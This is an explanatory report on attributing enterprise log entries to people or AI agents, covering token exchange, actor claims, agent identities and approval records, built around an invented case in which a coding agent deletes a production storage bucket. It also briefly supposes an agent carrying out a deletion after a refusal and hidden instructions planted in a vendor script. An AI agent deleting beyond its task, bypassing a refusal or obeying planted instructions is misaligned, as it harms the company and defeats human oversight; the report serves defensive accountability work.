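# Attributing actions to humans or AI agents in enterprise logs, and the limits of provenance for agent-made code and content

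## What an audit log must show when software agents act for people

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, with or without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write code, look up internal data and run computing infrastructure, often with the access of the employee who assigned the task. If an agent using that access deletes something it should not have, the company's records may show only the employee's name.

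Attribution means linking an action, or a piece of work, to its actor and its principal. The actor is the person or program that carries out the action. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the actor works, though technical standards often use the term more loosely for any identity, including software. Provenance is a related concept: the record of where code or content came from and what people and programs did to it afterwards.

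Attribution usually starts from an audit log, which the *audit log* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as "a chronological record of system activities". Email servers, payroll systems, code repositories and cloud services all keep audit logs, typically with one entry per event. NIST's rule on the content of entries, which Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page reproduces, requires each entry to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. A system can observe most of this itself, but it cannot observe who is at a keyboard in another building, so it has to get the identity from somewhere else.

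### Where the name comes from

The identity in an audit log comes from credentials. An employee signs in, usually with a password and a second proof such as a phone prompt. The company's identity system checks both and issues an access token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies the caller and specifies what they may do. Each later request carries the token. The receiving service checks that the token is genuine and permits the action, performs the action, and copies the account name into the log.

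The name in a log entry therefore shows whose credentials were used. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* documents the part of Amazon's cloud log that holds the caller's identity. That part shows the type of identity behind the request and which credentials the caller used. The first example is a request "made with the credentials of the IAM user named Alice", and a reader would have to infer that Alice made the request herself.

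For a long time, the account name in a log was good evidence of who had decided on an action. Credentials were fairly hard to obtain, and the software between the person and the service, such as a browser or command-line tool, made no choices of its own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, describes the clicks and form entries of ordinary software as a clear, auditable grant of intent. Even a script that ran overnight did what someone had written it to do, so the name still led back to a person's decision. Thieves stole passwords and colleagues shared them, but security teams could treat those cases as exceptions.

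Security rules rely on the same inference. A NIST control in FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, part of the US government's requirements for cloud services, requires organisations to give each user a unique identity and to associate it with "processes acting on behalf of those users". Another, in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, requires "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions, including deleting data. The purpose, according to an older NIST rule quoted in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, is that organisations should be able to trace actions to individual users and hold them accountable. The second control treats the person and the process as interchangeable. That did little harm while the process only did what the person had told it to do, but an AI agent chooses its own steps.

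### A deleted storage bucket

Take an invented case. An engineer at a company asks a coding agent to remove unused storage from the company's cloud account. The coding agent, which works with the engineer's access, asks a software vendor's agent for help, and the vendor's agent sends back a clean-up script. A few minutes later a production storage bucket disappears, a container of files on which the company's live services depend. The parties are the engineer, the company, the coding agent, the vendor, the vendor's agent, and the cloud provider whose storage service held the bucket and kept the log. In that log is this entry:

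`2026-11-12T14:07:31Z service=storage/eu-west source=10.2.8.14 user=engineer@company.example action=DeleteBucket target=prod-invoices result=success`

The entry has a value for each of NIST's six items, yet the storage service would write the same line whether the engineer read the script and ran it by hand or the coding agent ran it with the engineer's token while the engineer was at lunch. Even the source address would match if the agent runs on the engineer's laptop. If the agent runs on a server elsewhere, the address will differ. In Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a guide from a company that sells sign-in software, Vivek Kumar Maskara points out that the person and the agent may share neither a device nor an internet address. An unfamiliar address suggests an agent but doesn't prove it, because engineers also run commands from remote machines.

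*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes two ways of letting one party act for another. The coding agent's arrangement is impersonation, in which party A has party B's rights and is "indistinguishable from B" when using them. The agent acts with the engineer's credentials, so the storage service can identify only the engineer, even if the system that issued the token has a record that the agent holds it. Impersonation in this sense need not be fraudulent, since the engineer knows that the agent has the token.

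The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts for the engineer under credentials that name both, so the service can log both. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation for AI agents because services today often log an agent's call in the same form as the user's own. NIST's list of six items arguably covers both names already, since the coding agent is surely a "subject" associated with the deletion, but a service can record only the identities it receives.

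### Five questions inside "who did it"

Suppose the log did contain both names. The company would still not have everything that people want to know when they ask who deleted the bucket, because they are asking several things at once:

- Who carried out the action? Either the engineer or the coding agent sent the delete request.
- Who asked for it? The engineer asked the agent to remove *unused* storage. Perhaps nobody asked for this bucket to go.
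- Who authorised it? Someone at the company gave the engineer's account the right to delete buckets.
- Who made the code or text involved? The script came from the vendor's agent, which may have written it or copied it.
- Who is answerable? The engineer, the company and the vendor are all candidates.

With older software, the answer to most of these questions was the same person. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that the difficulty arises because the program that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct.

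A log can show who carried out an action only if the agent had its own identity and the service recorded it. When an agent impersonates a person, that condition isn't met, but the entry still names the person whose authority the agent used. An investigator who sees an engineer's name will be wrong less often by reading the entry as "this happened on the engineer's authority" than as "the engineer did this".

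The storage log records much less about who made the request. The engineer typed the request to the coding agent, and it survives only if the company kept a record of that session. Even a full record requires some interpretation, because the engineer wrote "unused" and the agent decided which buckets that meant.

In the log, `result=success` shows that the engineer's account had permission to delete buckets, but an administrator may have granted that permission years ago with no agent in mind. Surapani and colleagues ask whether the right principal authorised this specific action, within the scope that the principal intended. In their view, a valid credential does not settle that question. A log can help answer it if the company requires a person to approve each deletion, because the log can then record who approved it and when. Maskara suggests explicit approval for deleting files, exporting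 customer data and sending money, and advises against it for low-risk steps such as reading a calendar.

The storage log doesn't show who made the script, because the storage service received a request to delete a bucket and never saw the code that produced it. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate maps, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it went. In the bucket case, authority passed from the company through the engineer to the coding agent, while the script came from the vendor's agent, which had no authority over the company's storage.

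Law, contracts and company policy determine who is answerable, and logs supply only evidence. Kolhe (2026), a director at the identity vendor Okta, argues in *The Attribution Gap* that agents are not legal persons and cannot testify, so every action must trace back to a human whom others can hold accountable. One of Kolhe's examples suggests that this goes too far. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount was available retroactively. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument because the airline is responsible for all the information on its website. That reasoning does not depend on which employee set up the chatbot or with what permission. Such records matter more when the parties later divide the blame, as the company and the vendor would have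 to do over the bucket.

Inside companies, too, the party named in the log is often not the one held responsible. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) asked IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. The most common answer was security or IT teams (28%), followed by development or engineering teams (25%). Only 6% named the user who had started the agent, and 15% were unsure.

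### How common the problem is

Baron's report is also the source of the widely repeated figure that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell AI agents' actions from those of humans. Another widely repeated figure, that only 28% of organisations can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in every environment, comes from a different survey. Both figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes guidance and surveys on cloud security, and both have changed slightly as people have repeated them.

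The Cloud Security Alliance press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) is based on an online survey that gathered 228 responses in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Baron found that 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish agent from human actions. The remaining 68% covers every other answer, including those of people who can usually tell, but the headline omits the word "very". In addition, 18% of respondents reported using no agents, so any of them who answered this question had no agent actions to distinguish from human ones.

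The 28% figure comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). According to the press release from Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the survey received 285 responses in September and October 2025, and Strata Identity, another identity vendor, funded it and co-wrote the questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the breakdown: 28% could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" in all environments, 46% only in some, and 9% not at all, while 16% were unsure. Strata's own blog words the finding as tracing actions to a "human sponsor", but tracing an action to a system may only identify the server it came from, leaving the principal unknown. So the share that can always trace an action to a person is at most 28% and could be well below that. Many respondents also had little experience to draw on, since only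 40% of organisations had agents in production.

Baron's survey found similar proportions. In it, 25% of respondents strongly agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, which is close to the 28%. In total, 69% agreed, which is close to the 74% in the Strata survey who could trace actions in at least some environments. Together, the two surveys suggest that about a quarter of respondents were confident of tracing agents' actions and nearly half more could do it partly or thought they could.

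Baron also asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts, and respondents could evidently give more than one answer. Agents operate under a human user's identity for 31% of respondents, as in the engineer's log line, and under a shared or generic service account for 43%. A shared account can be worse for attribution, because its log entries may not identify the agent or the person it worked for. Only 36% give the agent a dedicated identity.

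All of these findings are professionals' opinions of their own organisations, and a third CSA survey, paid for by the agent-security company Token Security, gives some reason to treat such opinions with caution. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 68% of 418 respondents in January 2026 had high confidence in their visibility into AI agents (the match with Baron's figure is a coincidence), but 82% had discovered agents they did not know about within the past year. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least half were confident and had also found unknown agents. These answers can be consistent, since a company that searches hard will find more agents and may be right to be confident.

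CSA does not describe any of the three survey samples as random, and even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey measured. All three surveys relied on online questionnaires. In a direct test, testers would give security teams log entries whose actors the testers already knew and count how many the teams attributed correctly.

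## Choosing the identity an agent acts under

Before an agent runs, someone has to decide whose credentials it will hold, and that decision limits which names can reach the log. Baron's survey found companies giving agents an employee's identity, a shared account or an identity of their own. A fourth arrangement, delegation, puts the employee and the agent in the same token. For the deleted bucket, the storage service could log any of these entries, shown here without the time, source address and result:

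| Credentials the agent uses | Log entry |
|---|---|
| The engineer's own | `user=engineer@company.example action=DeleteBucket target=prod-invoices` |
| A service account that many agents share | `user=svc-automation action=DeleteBucket target=prod-invoices` |
| The agent's own | `user=agent-coding action=DeleteBucket target=prod-invoices` |
| A delegated token | `user=engineer@company.example actor=agent-coding action=DeleteBucket target=prod-invoices` |

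### When each choice is defensible

*AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, part of AWS's design guidance for AI agents, lists reusing a person's credentials for an agent among the practices to avoid. Such impersonation is defensible if the agent only suggests commands and the engineer reads and runs each one, since the engineer is then the actor. It is hard to avoid with agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing, because they use the same pages as a person. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. A company that accepts impersonation in these cases can still limit it, since RFC 8693, the token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, allows impersonation tokens to be limited in scope, short-lived or single-use.

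A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. When many agents share one, an investigator has to consider every agent that could use it. Sharing does little harm where agents only read unimportant data. It is also reasonable for an old system that accepts only a single key, provided the company puts a gateway in front of it. South describes a gateway that reads a token naming both the user and the agent, then swaps it for the key the old system expects. The old system's log then shows the shared account, and the gateway's log shows the user and agent, as long as no agent can obtain the key and bypass the gateway.

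A separate identity suits an agent that runs without a request from anyone, such as one that looks for unused storage every night. Amazon Web Services (AWS) grants permissions through roles, which a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS recommends a separate role for each type of agent, named in a fixed pattern such as `agent-role-<agent-name>` and tagged as an agent's. It also recommends an organisation-wide rule that stops anything with that tag from taking on a role meant for people. Without the rule, a misconfigured agent could switch to a human role, and its actions would again look like a person's.

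AWS distinguishes separate identities from separate permissions and notes that companies often confuse the two. A company could give the coding agent its own identity but also give it all the engineer's permissions. If the agent then deleted a production storage bucket, the log would correctly record the agent as the actor, but the separate identity would not have prevented the deletion. The cloud provider would have refused the request if the agent's role had no permission to delete production storage.

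The weakness of a separate identity is that the log entry does not show the agent's principal, so the company has to look that up in a register of its agents. Surapani and colleagues say each record should contain the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope and duration of its authority, and whatever evidence an investigator would need later. They also propose marking agents as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that switching an agent off does not delete its record. Without that record, the company may be unable to trace an agent named in a two-year-old log entry.

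Delegation fits an agent that works at an employee's request, as the coding agent did. It takes more work to set up, because the agent needs its own identity before a token can name it, and both the identity system and the receiving service have to support tokens that name both the employee and the agent. South points out that agents can alternate between working alone and working for a user, so one agent may need both kinds of credentials. If the coding agent also runs a nightly check, that work belongs under the agent's own name. Running it on a token left over from the engineer's last request would attribute the check to the engineer, who never asked for it.

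### How token exchange works

RFC 8693 extends OAuth, a widely used family of standards for letting software act with a user's permission. The company's identity system takes the part of the *authorization server*, the system that issues tokens. For the coding agent, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The engineer signs in and receives a token. In the exchange it serves as the *subject token*, which identifies the party the agent will act for.
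2. The agent signs in as itself and receives a token of its own, the *actor token*. In WSO2's *Token Exchange for AI Agents*, the manual for one identity server that supports the standard, the agent does this with an agent ID and a secret.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the identity system. It can also state which service it wants to call and which permissions it wants there.
4. The identity system validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer.
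5. If the answer is yes, it issues a new token that names both, and the agent presents that token to the storage service.

The standard leaves much of the fourth step to whoever runs the server. Jones and colleagues require the server to validate each token but do not fix the criteria. WSO2's server, for example, checks that the agent is registered and active. To help with validation, Jones and colleagues include an optional field, `may_act`, which names a party entitled to act for the user. In their worked example, the user's token names an administrator under `may_act`, the actor token belongs to that administrator, and the server issues a token with both names. The field records only eligibility, so it cannot show that the engineer assigned this particular task.

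The new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://storage.cloud.example",
  "exp": 1794492900,
  "scope": "buckets.list buckets.delete",
  "sub": "engineer@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-coding"
  }
}
```

Each field is a *claim*. The issuer (`iss`) is the company's identity system, and the audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token. The expiry time (`exp`) is 14:15 UTC on the day of the deletion, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The subject (`sub`) is the engineer, the actor (`act`) is the agent, and `scope` lists the permissions. The issuer normally signs the token, so the storage service can detect any changes to it.

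After the exchange, the agent still holds the engineer's original token, which remains valid unless the identity system made it single-use. That token names only the engineer, so the agent could keep using it to impersonate the engineer at any service that accepts it. The token's audience field can prevent this. In the standard's delegation example, the user's original token is meant only for the identity system, while Auth0 issues the original token for the agent's own service. A storage service that checks the audience would refuse both tokens.

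The exchange also does not create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the engineer withdraws the agent's access at 14:05, a token issued at 14:00 may still work until it expires, so the main protection is to give tokens short lifetimes.

### Reading a chain of agents

Suppose the coding agent hands the deletion to a second agent, which the company runs for storage work. The storage agent exchanges the token again and presents its own actor token. The identity system puts the new name on the outside and nests the earlier one beneath it:

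```json
{
  "sub": "engineer@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-storage",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-coding"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` is the current actor, and the most deeply nested one is the earliest. To follow events in order, a reader starts with `sub`, goes to the innermost `act` and works outwards. Here, the engineer instructed the coding agent, which instructed the storage agent, which sent the request. Someone who reads from top to bottom will wrongly conclude that the engineer instructed the storage agent directly.

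In the standard, Jones and colleagues write that the service receiving the token must consider only "the token's top-level claims and the party identified as the current actor" when it decides whether to allow a request. Prior actors in the nested claims are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". So the storage service may refuse the request because `agent-storage` has no right to delete production buckets, but not because `agent-coding` appears as a prior actor.

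That restriction covers only part of the `act` claim. A service that ignored `act` altogether would apply the engineer's permissions to any agent whose token named the engineer as its subject. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft that builds on RFC 8693, calls this a confused-deputy weakness, in which someone exploits a program's legitimate access for a purpose its owner did not approve. The draft recommends that services check the subject and the current actor as a pair. The company can then let the engineer delete production buckets and let the coding agent work for the engineer, but forbid the agent from deleting anything on the engineer's behalf.

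The nested names record the history for people who need it, but RFC 8693 does little to ensure that the history survives. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating the path over several exchanges. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile* would forbid issuers to drop or rewrite earlier actors, and would require them to reject a request whose chain exceeds their limit rather than silently shorten the chain. A rejected request is much better for an investigator than a successful one with a name missing. The draft suggests supporting at least four actors when a chain crosses between organisations, and Auth0 allows at most five hops.

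### How fine the identity should be

A name like `agent-coding` could refer to a product, one team's installation of it, or a single session. A separate draft, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), describes the usual arrangement, in which a platform registers once, receives one client identifier, and runs many agents under it at the same time. All of those agents appear under one identity to the services they call. The following names, for an imaginary product called Codebot, show what more specific identities would add.

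| Level | Name in the log | What the name leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | `codebot` | Which team ran it, with which tools and permissions |
| Deployment | `codebot/infrastructure` | Which of the team's sessions sent the request |
| Running instance | `codebot/infrastructure/session-417` | Whether the main agent or one of its helpers sent it |
| Sub-agent | `codebot/infrastructure/session-417/helper-3` | Why it sent the request |

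With only the product's name, the company knows which vendor to contact but has to search for the responsible team. A deployment name identifies an owner and a set of permissions, but the company can't use it to stop one misbehaving session without stopping the team's others, or to find the conversation in which the engineer asked for *unused* storage to be removed. With the instance name, the company can do both.

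Sub-agents are helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Surapani and colleagues describe how context is lost when the main agent gives a sub-agent a partial description of the task, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The receiving service can verify the credential but cannot determine whose task the call belongs to. In McGuinness's instance draft, each sub-agent presents evidence of its own identity and gets its own place in the chain. AWS has a simpler measure for when a parent agent takes on a sub-agent's role, which is to put the parent's identifier in the session name.

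The running instance seems the right minimum identity for an agent that can delete or change things, because identifying the instance lets readers trace a log entry to a particular request. A deployment name is probably enough for an agent that only reads low-risk data. Helpers need their own names if they have different permissions or instructions.

Fine-grained identities help only if the platform manages them properly. McGuinness's instance draft requires each identifier to be unique, to stay the same for the life of the instance, and never to be reassigned to another instance that an auditor might confuse with the first. The identifier also must not be derived from a cryptographic key, because replacing the key would make the same agent look like a new one. The identity system can check the signature on an identifier but cannot check whether the platform follows these rules. If a platform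 gives one identifier to a whole pool of sessions, the log will look precise but will identify the agent no more specifically than a deployment name would.

The same draft lets a platform state which AI model an agent runs. That field describes the main model in the agent's configuration, but the platform may send individual steps to other models, so the field does not establish which model chose to delete the bucket. Naming instances also reduces privacy, because every service an instance calls can link that instance's requests. McGuinness recommends limiting each instance to one task or session, which keeps those linked histories short and also makes the log easier to read.

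### Labels that mark an actor as an AI agent

So far, only the company's naming habits tell a reader that `agent-coding` is an AI agent. Mora, Dingle and McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Entity Profiles*, propose standard labels for this. One, `client_profile`, describes the software that started the sign-in. The other, `sub_profile`, describes the subject of the token, which might be a user, a service or an AI agent. The *OAuth Actor Profile* puts `sub_profile` inside the actor claim as well:

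```json
"act": {
  "sub": "agent-coding",
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

The inner `iss` identifies whose naming scheme the agent's name belongs to, since two organisations could each have an `agent-coding`. The draft forbids treating it as the issuer of the token, which may be a different system.

Under the draft, a service must treat an unlabelled actor as unclassified, rather than assume it is a person or an ordinary program, and should apply its stricter rules. Issuers may have a reason to omit the label, because it would show other organisations how a company uses automation. The drafts also contain no test for what counts as an AI agent. Under McGuinness's instance draft, whoever vouches for the software decides whether it is an agent, a script or an assistive tool, so two companies could label the same program differently.

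These labels have no official standing yet. The *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* is an individual proposal without a standards group behind it, and its first version lapsed on 1 November 2026. Auth0 has adopted it all the same. Where the agent appears in an Auth0 token depends on how the agent obtained it:

- With *client credentials*, the agent signs in alone. The agent is in `sub` and the token names no user.
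- With a *standard login*, a user signs in through the agent. The user is in `sub` and the agent is in `act`.
- With an *on-behalf-of exchange*, the agent trades in a token that the user obtained through another application. The user is in `sub`, the agent is in `act`, and the original application is nested beneath it.

The nested entry in the last case may be a web application the user signed in through, so an investigator should not assume every name in a chain belongs to something that made choices. The labels would resolve this, but Auth0 includes them only for services whose operators have enabled them. It warns those operators that some of their software may treat every `sub` value as a user.

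That assumption fails elsewhere too. AWS describes a custom arrangement for Cognito, its sign-in product, that puts the agent in `sub` and the user in a field called `onBehalfOf`. Both arrangements record the same two parties, but a company that collects logs from both has to map them to the same fields before searching them. Otherwise, a search for everything the engineer did will miss some of the work done by the engineer's agents and mix the rest with the engineer's own.

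Other vendors have their own systems. South names Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and an Okta product among those that aim to let companies discover, approve and audit agents much as they do human users, and reports limited interoperability between them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, recommends applying existing standards for OAuth and for software identities rather than creating new ones for agents. This is probably the practical choice for a company that wants both names in its log now, since the basic `act` claim has been in a published standard since 2020 and the labels can be added later.

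### What the actor claim cannot establish

A token without an `act` claim does not prove that a person acted alone. The actor token is optional in RFC 8693, and an exchange with only a subject token can only produce impersonation. Even when the agent supplies both tokens, RFC 8693 lets the server decide whether the new token will name both parties. A missing claim is good evidence of human action only if the company has blocked every other way for an agent to obtain the engineer's credentials.

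When the claim is present, its accuracy depends on the server that issued the token. The storage service can verify that the company's identity system signed the names, but it has to trust that the system checked them. This matters most for earlier actors. According to the *OAuth Actor Profile*, only the outer token's signature covers the nested entries, and nobody may treat them as independently authenticated. If the issuer made a mistake about the coding agent, or an attacker controlled the issuer, the storage agent's token would carry the error under a valid signature.

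Two proposals would reduce this dependence. In McGuinness's *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (2026), each agent signs a statement of its own part in the chain, so the issuer could not invent a participant without that participant's key. Prasad and colleagues define six kinds of chain, which differ in how much they disclose and in whether the actors can be verified or are only declared. Both proposals are drafts and add keys and signatures for every agent in the chain.

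Even with signatures, the current actor could be misidentified. Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies the coding agent's token will appear in the log as the coding agent. The remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key and make the caller prove that it holds the key. Misidentification can also occur when a token is exchanged for a new one. If the exchange request has no actor token, WSO2's server carries the existing chain forward unchanged, so a second agent that received the coding agent's token and left out its own could obtain a new token that still named the coding agent as the current actor.

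Agents on laptops are harder to verify. McGuinness explains that a platform can confirm that it opened a session for a signed-in account and tied a key to that session, but it cannot confirm that the laptop is uncompromised. Anyone with an engineer's platform login can start agent sessions in the engineer's name, and every token issued in those sessions will correctly identify the agent as the engineer's.

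Finally, the claim shows who held authority, not why the agent chose the action. Even a delegated token would have left the vendor's agent out of the log, because that agent only supplied the script. The entry would look the same whether the coding agent had misread "unused", the script had contained an error, or someone had hidden instructions in the script for the coding agent to follow.

More specific permissions can narrow the question a little. A permission such as `buckets.delete` covers every bucket in the account, and Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary OAuth permissions do not describe the task a user had in mind. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets the agent request permission for a particular transaction. The company could have used it to require the agent to request the deletion of `prod-invoices` by name, and shown that request to the engineer, who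 might have recognised the bucket.

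## Recording the actor where the action takes effect

A token that names both the engineer and the coding agent helps an investigator only if some system records both names. Up to three systems could have recorded the deletion of `prod-invoices`: the coding agent, a gateway between the agent and the company's services, and the storage service.

### The agent, the gateway and the service

The coding agent's log has the most detail. It can hold the engineer's request, the message to the vendor's agent, the script that came back and the commands the coding agent ran. Without it, nobody is likely to find out why the agent treated this bucket as unused. But if the agent ran the script with one command, its log may have one line for that command and nothing for the requests the script sent. The log can also be wrong about the result. If the connection dropped just after the storage service received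 the request, the agent would log an error for a deletion that succeeded. Finally, the agent whose conduct is in question writes the log, often on a laptop where it can edit files.

A gateway receives agents' calls, checks them against the company's rules and forwards the ones it allows. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, so a gateway can log calls from different agents in one format. It can also log the calls it refuses, which don't appear in the storage service's log because they never reach the service. It can't log calls that bypass it. For example, if the coding agent ran the vendor's script in a terminal, the script probably called the storage service directly.

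Software between a caller and a service can also hide the caller's identity from the service. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026), a post for the access-control company Teleport, describes an agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. A user asks the agent to list some storage buckets, a tool makes the request, and CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records a name like `agentcore-bot`. Ellin describes this as the default for companies that do not pass the user's identity along. AgentCore can now pass it along through token exchange (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026), but developers have to build their agents to use it.

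The storage service's log is still the best evidence that the deletion happened, because every request to the bucket reaches the service and is logged there, whether it came from the agent, the gateway or the engineer directly. The service also carries out the deletion, so it can log the result, whereas the agent and the gateway can log only the requests they sent and the replies they received. The log is stronger evidence in this case because the cloud provider runs the service, so neither the engineer nor the coding agent writes the entry.

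The service's log may omit what an agent did, depending on its settings. Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents, for example, gives agents virtual desktops on which to operate ordinary office programs. IT Brief New Zealand reports that CloudTrail logs when an agent connects to a desktop and when the session ends, but logs individual tool calls only if the customer has configured it to. If the customer hasn't done so before an incident, the log will show that an agent was connected but not what it did.

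So the actor's name belongs in the service's log, and the other two logs can explain the entry. A company's developers can copy the names from the token into every entry for services they build, but for services it buys, the company relies on the log fields the vendor provides.

### Five labels for the actor

A reader cannot tell from a name alone what kind of actor sent a request, or whether anyone was supervising it. Five labels cover most cases if the company decides in advance what evidence each one requires.

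| Label | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Human | A sign that a person sent this request, such as a session on a workstation where the company allows no agents |
| Agent with a person's approval | The agent's identity, and a record of someone approving this action |
| Agent unattended | The agent's identity, and evidence that it acted without anyone approving this step |
| Other automation | The identity of a program that follows fixed steps, such as a nightly backup script |
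| Unknown | Anything less |

An action can be "unattended" even when someone asked for the work. If the engineer assigned the clean-up and went to lunch, the coding agent deleted the bucket unattended, but the engineer was still the principal. The label therefore needs its own field, separate from the names of the actor and the principal.

Datadog, whose software monitors other companies' systems, already uses something close to the two agent labels. Its *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes a mode field with two values for Datadog's own AI agents. `interactive` means a user was present and approved the action, and `autonomous` means the agent responded to a system trigger with no user involved. The deletion during the engineer's lunch fits neither mode, since a user started the work but did not approve the deletion.

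The same guide shows why readers should not assume that an entry without the mode field records a person's work. Datadog is adding its agents to this scheme one at a time. Most actions by its agent for investigating outages carry the field, but some do not yet. Its chat agent's actions carry it when the user works on the full chat page but not when the user opens the small chat panel. Datadog's log also does not distinguish agents that customers build or buy elsewhere from ordinary use of an access key.

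Suppose that engineers' accounts delete 1,000 buckets in a year, that agents carry out 300 of those deletions, and that the company's tools detect 200 of the 300. If the log labels the other 800 deletions "human", 100 of those labels are wrong, or one in eight. If agents delete 300 buckets again the next year and improved tools detect all of them, the logged number of agent deletions will rise by 50% even though the actual number hasn't changed.

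The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. An investigator who sees an "unknown" entry will look for more evidence, but one who sees "human" may treat it as a finding and stop looking, leaving an employee to explain something they did not do. The draft standard for labelling actors in tokens similarly forbids services to assume that an unlabelled actor is a person.

A company that adopts this rule will probably find that most of its entries are "unknown" at first. It is better to find out which systems produce these entries and add evidence there than to fill in the most likely answer, even though so many unknowns are uncomfortable to report. The work should start with the systems where an agent could do the most damage. It also helps to record the basis for each label, because a signed token is stronger evidence of an agent than a request from an unfamiliar address.

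When the company knows that an agent acted but cannot tell whether anyone approved the step, the actor field should still contain the agent's name, and the label should read "unknown".

### Approval as an event of its own

An approval is an action too. A person takes it, at a particular time, usually before the agent acts and sometimes on another device. If the log reduces it to `approved=true` on the deletion, a reader cannot tell who approved, when, or what they thought they were approving. Suppose the company had required approval for deletions and recorded each one separately:

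```
14:06:58Z event=approval id=ap-2291 approver=engineer@company.example
          actor=codebot/infrastructure/session-417
          action=DeleteBucket target=logs-2023 decision=approved

14:07:31Z event=action approval=ap-2291 principal=engineer@company.example
          actor=codebot/infrastructure/session-417
          action=DeleteBucket target=prod-invoices result=success
```

The engineer approved the deletion of `logs-2023`, and the agent used that approval to delete `prod-invoices`. If the log recorded only `approved=true`, the engineer would appear to have approved deleting `prod-invoices`. Separate records of the approval and the request also allow a gateway to compare the two and refuse a request whose target does not match.

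An approval record needs the time, the decision, an expiry time, the action and target exactly as the approver saw them, and the identity of the approver, who may not be the person who assigned the task. Refusals need to be recorded too. If the engineer had refused the deletion and the agent had then found another way to carry it out, the record of that refusal would be the most important evidence in the investigation.

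What the approver saw matters because agents can ask for approval at different levels of detail. A coding agent might ask, "Run `cleanup.sh`?" An engineer who agrees has approved the script but may not know that it names the bucket `prod-invoices`, so the record should not list the bucket as something the engineer approved. It should include a copy of the script or its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file.

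Some agents also offer an option such as "always allow this command", which lets them run the command in future without asking. The log should record an engineer's acceptance of this option separately and label actions taken under it "agent unattended", since nobody considered them individually. Otherwise, a deletion could look supervised because an engineer had accepted the option months earlier.

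Finally, the agent that requests an approval should not be the only source of the approval record. The gateway or the company's identity system can show the request to the person, collect the answer and log both. Datadog's guide records the approval in the action's mode. This makes approvals easy to search for, but the value `interactive` doesn't show what was on the user's screen.

### An agent on an engineer's laptop

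All this is hardest to arrange on the engineer's own machine, where coding agents most often run. The agent shares the engineer's terminal and network address, and usually the engineer's credentials. According to AWS, developers who connect an agent to its cloud services choose the agent's credentials in a settings file, and they often choose their own administrator credentials, a role shared by the team, or even a production role. Companies often made those permissions broad because they expected a person to use judgment before acting on them.

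In December 2026, Aidan Steele, who writes about AWS, published a way to distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) divides the task into detecting that an agent caused a request, proving to a remote system that the detection is genuine, and recording the result in CloudTrail.

Coding agents are fairly easy to detect because they generally identify themselves to the programs they start. When an agent starts a program, it passes *environment variables*, named values that the new program can read. Several agents include a marker for the current session: Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`, Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` and Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. The marker identifies the conversation as well as the product. Steele suggests using it to trace a missing storage bucket to the conversation that led to its disappearance,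 which is what the invented company needs to do.

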